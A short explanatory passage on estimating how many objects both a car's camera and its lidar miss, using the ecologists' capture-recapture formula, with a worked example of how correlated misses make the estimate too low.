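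Disagreement can also give a miss rate without any labels. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times, and the same calculation works for two sensors. If $a$ objects appear only to the camera, $b$ only to the lidar and $c$ to both, and the misses are independent, the number that neither sensor found is about

$$\frac{a\,b}{c}$$

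This estimate is too low when the same objects are hard for both the camera and the lidar to detect. Suppose that's the case for 10,000 objects with the same mix of easy and hard ones as before. On average, the camera alone detects 329 of them, the lidar alone detects 329, and both detect 9,181. The formula then estimates that both sensors missed 12 objects, but they actually missed 161. To find the other 149, testers would need a view without the car's blind spots, such as one from a roadside camera that can see behind the parked van.
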